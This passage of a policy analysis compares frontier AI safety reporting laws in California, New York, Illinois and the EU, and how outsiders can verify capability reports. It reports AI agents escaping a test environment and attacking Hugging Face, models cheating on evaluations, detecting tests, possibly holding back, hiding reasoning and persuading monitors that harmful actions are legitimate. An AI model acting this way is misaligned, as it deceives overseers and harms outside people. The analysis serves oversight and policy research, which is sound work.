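| What they report | Framework, summaries of results, incidents within 15 days | Framework, transparency reports, incidents within 72 hours | Framework, summaries of results, incidents | Framework, full report on each model, incidents within 2 to 15 days |
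| To whom | The public, and the Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal use | The public, and the Department of Financial Services for incidents | The public and the state | The AI Office, with some summaries for the public |
| What they may withhold | Trade secrets and details that affect security or public safety | Similar | Similar | Little from the AI Office, much more from the public |
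| Who checks | Nobody has to | A new state office, without a compulsory audit | An independent auditor every year from 2028 | The AI Office and, in many cases, outside evaluators |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law specifies that this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whereas the EU's energy form does not specify what to include in training energy.

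The reports concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

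A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework covering ten topics, including how it sets capability thresholds, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved. Smaller developers of such models publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

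Some information goes only to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. All developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If someone's life is in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

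Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But the law gives officials no routine right to read that text and no procedure for overruling a redaction. Reports sent to the state are exempt from public records requests, although the agency must produce an anonymised summary of incidents each year from 1 January 2027.

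The law does not require an outsider to check any of this. The framework must explain how the developer approaches third-party assessment, but a developer could comply by explaining that it makes little use of such assessment. The main safeguard against false reports is that employees responsible for managing these risks can take concerns about a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, and the law forbids retaliation against them.

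Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. The maximum is $1 million, which for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue is 0.01 per cent of that revenue, compared with a ceiling of 3 per cent under the AI Act. SB 53's penalty clause also covers only large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would face no fine under the law.

Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. One version would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date meant to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. Late amendments removed public reporting of internal-use assessments and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Another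 California Assembly analysis called the bill "a very light-touch approach" and much narrower than SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed.

### New York and Illinois

New York dropped much the same provisions from its law. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The original bill would have let the Attorney General seek $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final law has lower fines and no third-party audit. The final law kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which is a fifth of the time California allows.

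New York's law, unlike California's, creates a new office to administer it. The office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, and can make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It will share enforcement with the Attorney General, the law firm Davis Polk explains, and large developers will pay charges that fund the oversight. These developers must also register, so the office will have a list of the companies it oversees, which no EU country had for its data centres. If its rulemaking power extends to the content of reports, the office could require developers to describe their test conditions in a common format without another bill, which would probably help readers more than a larger fine.

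Illinois followed California closely but added an audit requirement. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, as the first state law to require independent third-party safety audits. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Most provisions start on 1 January 2027, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini says the framework and audit requirements start a year later.

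The audit checks only whether companies comply with their own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A developer that promised a weak test and ran it as promised would pass. The developer also hires the auditor, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, an arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. Illinois has until 2028 to change this, though it may need new legislation.

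### The EU's duties for models with systemic risk

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of California's. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching it, or of learning that one will. The provider then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

The Code of Practice's safety and security chapter requires companies that sign it to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. A signatory sends the AI Office its framework and, normally by the time it releases a model, a report explaining what it tested, what it found and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), written as if by a hypothetical developer, illustrates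 the detail involved, with separate headings for qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources, suitable and rigorous evaluations, and independent external assessors.

Under the Code, outside evaluators should generally test the model too, unless it resembles one already shown to be safe or the provider can't find anyone qualified. The provider publishes a summary of its framework and model report only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove sensitive material first. As a result, the European public may learn less than Californians do, even though the AI Office learns much more than any American state agency will.

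In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the Code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the Commission's first list of signatories. Refusing to sign doesn't remove a developer's duties under the Act.

### Frameworks and the first complaints

SB 53's preamble states that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all reported consistently or in enough detail. The law's main change was to make breaking a framework punishable by a fine. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with it.

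The first public complaint came within six weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high. The Midas Project read the framework as saying that a high rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI considered the wording ambiguous and said those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. It told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance".

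This dispute shows a weakness in letting companies write their own standards. OpenAI wrote the sentence, interpreted it and decided whether the model met the condition. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, so the threat of a fine gives developers a reason to be vague. An Illinois auditor could at least have asked to see how the company reached its decision before the release.

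A second complaint followed in September. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI released new models without publishing the risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This allegation is easier to settle than the first because anyone can check whether the assessments were published. Neither complaint appears to have led to a penalty.

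### The attack that did not count as an incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

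SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and Scott Wiener, the law's author, called that a mistake. The definition of a critical safety incident explains the gap. It includes four kinds of event:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's parameters that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion
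- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Nobody is known to have died or been hurt in the attack. A lawyer might argue that the agents deceived OpenAI, but would need evidence of how they escaped and what the test was designed to provoke. Under this definition, a developer can lose control of hundreds of agents for days without clearly having to report it to the state.

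The EU Code is broader. It requires a report within five days when a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is hurt. It would probably have covered an attack like this one, if it applied to models OpenAI had not yet released. The Code's other deadlines are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

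Incident reporting also depends on the developer noticing the incident. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts at discovery, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report than a careful one. An electricity meter records consumption even when nobody is watching it. A safety law could make reporting less dependent on chance discovery by requiring developers to keep complete logs of their agents' actions and review them regularly.

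### California's investigation and lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of the attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had reportedly started its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

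Bonta sued on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it had strict controls. It also says that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The company said it took misalignment seriously and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

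The complaint's caption cites the unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part later, because California's unfair competition law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes. Under the older laws, the state can ask a court to order changes to OpenAI's testing, whereas SB 53's own penalty clause provides only for fines. The state can also challenge misleading statements without proving that they concerned a risk to 50 lives.

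The definition of an incident mattered more here than the size of the fine. If SB 53 had required OpenAI to report each of the 80 losses of control and it had reported none, the maximum penalty would have exceeded $80 million. But under the law's actual definition, many or all of them may not have required a report.

Bonta's office also found it hard to get information. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages describing selected incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) summarises the charge as "stonewalling state investigations". A law giving officials a standing right to unredacted records would have avoided much of this dispute.

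Nobody outside the state government and the companies knows how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53, since the first annual summary isn't due until 2027. In Europe, no fine, market restriction or compulsory evaluation under the systemic-risk duties appears to have been made public. The AI Office's enforcement powers are only four months old, so this is weak evidence of whether providers comply.

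### How the industry responded

The leading developers have been more receptive to safety reporting than the technology industry was to energy reporting, provided that the rules stay light. OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but after the Hugging Face attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A month later, the Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI, was still opposing California's data centre package.

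The industry disagreed over audits. The NYU Stern Center reports that New York quietly removed its audit requirement after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced. Technology lobbyists then opposed the Illinois bill, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not join them.

The response was probably friendlier partly because a safety summary describes the developer's own tests against its own thresholds, so it rarely shows that one company is worse than another. Energy figures make that comparison easy. Transparency laws are also milder than the alternatives legislators have considered, such as the power to stop a release. Most of the objections to energy rules came from trade associations, which have to defend members with large electricity bills and little interest in AI safety.

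Developers also want one national law instead of several state laws. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, proposed a federal framework that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, summarises as "reverse federalism". Congress would write the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and bar states from adding their own. The plan would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates advanced models.

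*The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill text from July, defines "deploy" and "foundation model" almost word for word as California's SB 53 does. A national rule would spare companies from reporting the same incident to several states under different deadlines. SB 53 partly allows for this, because California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports.

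The danger is that Congress might adopt the weakest version and stop states from improving it. In September a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed. The Illinois audit supports the coalition's position, since it exists only because a third state went further than the first two. Barmann reported in November that a comprehensive federal bill had not passed, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

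### Proposals to widen reporting

Several current proposals would do more than require reports. A draft by Senate negotiators would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A separate Senate measure would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). In its letter, the coalition asks for government-set safety standards and mandatory, independent audits. If the government set the standard, an auditor could fail a developer whose own framework was too weak, which the Illinois law doesn't allow.

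In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The concern is that models might speed up the creation of more capable models until people can no longer supervise the process properly. In its June blueprint, OpenAI reports early signs of this "recursive self-improvement" in today's systems. Existing safety reports mostly describe a finished model, so they can miss changes in how quickly a company builds the next one and how much people are involved.

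Part of such a disclosure could be counted, as energy use is. A developer knows how many chip-hours it gives to AI agents doing research, and it could report how many changes to its training code were made without human review. It is much harder to measure whether AI has made research twice as fast. A rule that covered only what can be counted would still let officials see a sudden increase.

The Trump administration has been more secretive, sharing its framework for evaluating advanced models with companies but not publishing it. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the framework seems to restrict a company's own staff from using a new model while the government evaluates it. That would address internal use more directly than SB 53's quarterly summaries do, but outsiders can't check whether companies comply without seeing the framework.

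### Whether publication helps wrongdoers

A detailed capability report could help people cause harm, a risk that energy reports hardly raise. Suppose testers show that a model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen. A full report would identify the step, the questions that got past the model's refusals and the extra tools that helped. Someone with access to the model could then repeat the work. An account of how agents escaped a test environment could point attackers to flaws that other companies haven't fixed.

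Even a score alone can help wrongdoers a little, by showing criminals which model to use or thieves which one is worth stealing. This is a weaker reason for secrecy, because people can often learn the same thing by trying the models or reading the company's marketing. Customers and the public also have a legitimate interest in knowing that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

California's legislators accepted the stronger form of the objection in SB 53, which exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from public records law on the ground that releasing them could endanger people or hamper the handling of an incident. The exemption is limited to named types of report, and the reason fits them, whereas the EU's confidentiality clause for data centres covered every figure to protect commercial interests.

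The usual reply is to give regulators full reports and the public summaries, much as Kolt and colleagues proposed. The EU Code comes close to this, but under SB 53 officials receive only summaries of internal-use assessments, and for released models they see the same redacted document as everyone else. The risk of helping wrongdoers justifies keeping a pathogen protocol off a company's website, but not withholding it from the few officials with the training and security clearance to judge it.

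A regulator's files could still leak, and a collection of every developer's most dangerous findings would attract attackers. This is a practical worry, since the complaint against OpenAI alleges that its agents got into foreign government databases holding health information. SB 53 restricts internal-use reports to staff who need to know their contents. Regulators could reduce the risk further by reading the most sensitive sections on the developer's premises and keeping only their own conclusions.

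Developers could also use public safety as an excuse for withholding embarrassing results. Under SB 53 the developer decides what to redact, and it can justify a redaction vaguely if a fuller explanation would reveal the redacted information. An official who had read the original could reject an unjustified redaction without publishing the dangerous part. They could, for instance, make the company disclose that a model crossed its biological threshold, that outsiders had two weeks to test it and that one safeguard failed, while keeping the test questions and laboratory steps confidential.

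A government could publish its thresholds, deadlines and grounds for blocking a release while keeping secret any test details that would help someone make a pathogen. Americans for Responsible Innovation compares the unpublished federal framework to bank regulation, in which outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. A bank's customers can also read the rules on capital without seeing anyone else's account.

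## Checking a capability result and checking an energy figure

The new safety laws let developers choose most of their own tests, so the value of a safety report depends heavily on whether outsiders can check it. An energy figure is much easier to check than a capability result, mainly because other companies have records of the electricity and chips used, while often only the developer has records of a capability test.

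### From an energy figure back to the meter

Suppose a developer reports that a 100-day training run used 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh). An auditor can start with the electricity bills. The utility keeps its own copies, so the developer can't alter the total without the utility's help. The bills cover everything at the site, so the run can't have used more than the billed total. If the site used only 60 GWh in those 100 days, the developer has overstated the run's energy use.

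Most developers would have more reason to understate the energy figure, and chip counts help to catch that. On the assumptions of the earlier worked example, 100 GWh corresponds to about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly 29,000 chips running continuously for 100 days. Purchase invoices or cloud bills show how many chips the developer had. A developer that had 29,000 chips for those 100 days but reported 10 GWh would have to explain what the other 26,000 were doing. If they were running experiments or serving customers, the scheduling records would show that too. The auditor can also check the energy against the declared training compute.

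The auditor and the developer may still disagree about whether to include cooling or failed runs, but the auditor can recalculate the total with or without them.

### From a capability score back to the test

OpenAI reported in 2025 that its o3 model scored 59 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as its earlier model o1. The biosecurity research group SecureBio developed the test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer.

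SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires a model to identify every correct answer. This time o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35, according to Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* OpenAI's report alone would suggest that o3 was no better than its predecessor at this work, but SecureBio's results show a clear improvement. All four scores can be accurate, since the easier format may stop distinguishing between models above a certain level of ability. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

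SecureBio could make this check because it had the questions and could access both models. An outsider has neither when a developer tests an unreleased model on private questions. For example, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no sample question. Reed and colleagues point out that readers can't tell whether the questions require simple facts or planning.

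A score also means little without something to compare it with. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts, which made the results look like steady progress within one product line. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the other three. The experts took the virology test in a harder format than the model did, so the comparison on that test favors the model.

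### How testing effort changes the result

The numbers in this example are invented. Two teams test the same model on 50 practice break-ins, and the developer's framework requires extra safeguards if the model solves at least 50 per cent:

| Test conditions | Tasks solved | Score | What the report states |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one attempt, no tools | 10 of 50 | 20% | Below the threshold |
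| Tools and four attempts at each task | 30 of 50 | 60% | Above the threshold |

Both reports are truthful, but only one leads to more safeguards. A developer that wants to release quickly has a reason to prefer the cheaper test.

Repeated attempts could explain almost all of the gap, even without tools. If each attempt has an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. Real gains are usually smaller, because a model tends to fail the same hard tasks each time.

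The fairer score depends on the danger. An attacker trying to break into a computer network quickly finds out whether an attempt worked and can keep trying, so the best of four attempts is a reasonable measure, and the best of 400 might be better. Someone following a model's laboratory advice may not learn for weeks that a step was wrong, and can't easily tell which of four different answers to trust, so the score from a single attempt is more realistic. A threshold that gives only a percentage is therefore incomplete, and a safety law should make developers state the conditions alongside it. Better still, developers could report scores at several levels of effort. If the score is still rising at the highest level, the testers haven't found the model's limit.

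Finding that limit is hard even for specialists. In June 2026, METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on trends in earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic.

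A low score shows what one team got out of a model, and another team may get more. A high score is better evidence, but models sometimes cheat, and cheating that nobody notices is reported as a success. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, built an automated monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations. AISI treats the monitor's count of cheating cases as a lower bound because it may miss some. In one capability test, a setup error had made the task impossible, and the model cheated so persistently that it triggered a security alert.

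### Tests that the model recognises

Like Volkswagen's cars, some AI models recognise when they are being tested. This is a particular problem for alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic also found that this model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than the company's other recent models, and said this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. OpenAI has the same difficulty with its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

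A model that suspects it is being tested may still act as it would anywhere else. But AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, according to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

Good behaviour in a test is now hard to interpret because it has two possible explanations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but disagree on whether to credit improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. Both organisations know far more about the models than any reader of a safety report does, so if they can't settle the question, a regulator with a 20-page summary can't either.

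Evaluators have often tried to check a capability result by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. This is becoming less reliable. AISI gave models mathematics problems and told them not to show their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes, 凤凰网科技 reports. Newer models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when instructed to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

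In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might deteriorate. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, affects some claims more than others. If a model solved 30 of 50 tasks, that result stands whatever the model suspected. A result of only ten is weaker evidence, since the model could have held back on purpose. A finding that the model never tried to deceive its user is weaker still if the model thought nearly every case was a test. A safety report should therefore give the share of tests in which the model voiced suspicion and describe what the testers did to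 make the tests realistic. Developers can do this without much embarrassment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### What METR could check at Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, and its reviews are the best public evidence of how much an outsider can check. The October 2026 review covered the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of 15 July.

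Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to the safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

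According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic had used a test of models' ability to act covertly as a stand-in for their ability to get past its internal monitoring. METR thought this a poor substitute because it missed approaches such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, which models had since used in real incidents. Some of the incidents also fitted a category of misbehaviour that Anthropic had argued was unlikely. The internal version described past cases of worrying behaviour and how the monitoring had responded, which led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than public information suggested. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had withheld and have people attack the monitoring system from end to end.

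An auditor who checked only whether "low" was the right answer would have passed this report. But the reason for that answer won't last. If the risk is low because models can't do much damage, it rises as they improve, and limiting it then depends on safeguards that METR doubts are adequate. An energy figure, by contrast, stays correct regardless of what the next model can do.

An earlier review had reached a similar verdict. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research, but it found the evidence in the February report inadequate and agreed only because of evidence that had appeared since. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in a survey of staff about their use of the model. This is the same kind of mistake as a data centre operator entering watts for kilowatts, and it is just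 as easy to fix once someone sees the raw data.

In November METR had much deeper access, and its specialists had read the confidential file. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but could say only that it was plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. By contrast, checking the declared compute against a threshold of 10^26 operations is mostly arithmetic.

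According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR therefore couldn't show the public why it reached its conclusions. It kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Deep access improved METR's own check, but everyone else still had to rely on METR's judgement.

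Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks outsiders shouldn't have to rely on METR so much. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge the risk for themselves and notice if an evaluator is incompetent or too friendly. Cotra accepts that readers will have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but thinks they shouldn't also have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

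### Standards for writing up a test

A common reporting format would help readers even where nobody can rerun the test. The most developed one is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Its 28 criteria include the number and type of questions, the exact version of the model, the methods for drawing out its best performance, and the scores of human experts. A developer should also state which safeguards were active, because a model that refuses to answer gets a low score even if it could answer correctly.

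McCaslin and colleagues propose that an independent body, such as a government institute, read any details too dangerous to publish and add a statement to the report. This is stricter than the redaction rules in California's SB 53, which don't require anyone outside the company to see the unredacted text.

STREAM grades the write-up of a test, not the quality of the test. A developer could earn full marks for clearly describing a weak test, though an expert could at least see the weakness from the description.

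Reed and colleagues applied the criteria to the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reports from spring 2025, which came out before the standard did. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of 23 criteria, but individual tests met far fewer. The best-documented test in Google's report fully or partly met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Anthropic and 11 of 20 for OpenAI. None of the three reports gave an example question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a result that would have changed the developer's mind. These were among the most detailed reports available at the time, so the rest of the industry presumably did worse. The grading takes judgement. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, and the team settled a few disagreements by majority vote.

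The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a team led by Stanford researchers, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models, from training data to effects on society. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the two averages aren't strictly comparable because the team changed the indicators and added companies. In the 2025 edition, ten of 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact, such as energy use. Those three companies did publish the biological and chemical test results that Reed and colleagues graded. They therefore published some results that outsiders can barely check, while withholding energy figures that outsiders could check with a few invoices.

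One explanation is that safety results help a developer argue that its product is safe to sell, while an energy figure reveals its training compute and brings no benefit. If so, what companies disclose voluntarily is a poor guide to what they could report if a law required it.

### Four ways of checking a safety report

| Check | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator reruns the test | Whether the score holds under the stated conditions | Whether more effort would produce a higher score |
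| An accredited evaluator reviews the evidence | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Much that the public can verify, if the evidence stays secret |
| An auditor checks the process | Whether the developer ran the promised tests and reported them accurately | Whether those tests were good enough |
| A whistleblower comes forward | Whether the developer hid or altered a result | Anything the staff don't know or won't risk reporting |

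Rerunning a capability test is the closest equivalent to taking a second meter reading. Governments can do it on a useful scale, since AISI has studied more than 30 leading systems in two years. But running a capability test can be dangerous in a way that reading a meter isn't. In 9 of 43 runs of an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

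AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after it reported the incident in August. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. A regulator may thus have to suspend its most important tests for weeks while developers go on releasing models. AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it, so a safer test may be less realistic.

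Accredited evaluators can examine more than a score if they get enough time and material. 春夏冬 reports that when SecureBio reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February report, it received the unredacted text and 110 further pages, and Anthropic answered more than 70 questions over two months. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. Anthropic could also review and edit the text. A safety report could call both exercises "external review", so a law should make developers state how long the reviewers had, what they saw and who controlled the final wording.

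Anthropic has since gone further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a six-person METR team employee-like access. The team doesn't get customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't block the team's findings, but it can remove certain kinds of information and makes the final decision on what qualifies.

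*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its staff have social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to turn down the audit. The point about Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is hard to dispute, since an evaluator that can lose its access has a reason to soften its criticism. The October review was frank, but one frank review doesn't show how METR would act if a finding threatened a major release. Accreditation by law could fix this by giving evaluators a right of access and setting rules on conflicts of interest. The way evaluators are paid would still need attention, as the Gujarat audits showed. Anthropic favours a pooled or government fund in the long run, but for now it pays Accenture, another of its evaluators,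 directly.

Auditors who check the process need less scientific expertise. They can check that the developer tested the version it released, ran every test in its framework and reported all the results. Such an auditor would have caught the miscounted survey answer. Illinois will require roughly this kind of audit from 2028.

Whistleblowers matter more for capability reports than for energy reports. A utility still has the bill if a developer hides some of its electricity use, but if the developer deletes an alarming test result, the staff who saw it may be the only evidence left. A regulator can't count on staff to come forward, though, because someone must both know about the problem and be willing to risk their career to report it. Whistleblowers can also be wrong about what a result means.

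### Whether a report nobody can verify is worth having

A sceptic could conclude that safety reports are worthless until someone can measure capabilities the way a meter measures energy. Cotra's view lends this some support. She writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and she would rather outsiders produce new evidence than audit existing claims.

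But even rough reports are useful when the same company repeats them. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) compares the August report with February's. Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Neither phrase has an exact meaning, but the change gives a regulator reason to ask what happened in between. The comparison works only if the method stays much the same. Anthropic revised two of its thresholds between the reports, and its best tests of automated research had become too easy to distinguish one model from the next.

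Some statements are also believable without a check because they embarrass the company that makes them, and a company that only wanted to reassure people would leave them out. The August report disclosed that Anthropic had failed to notice a gap in a safety filter for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi discusses other such disclosures, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources.

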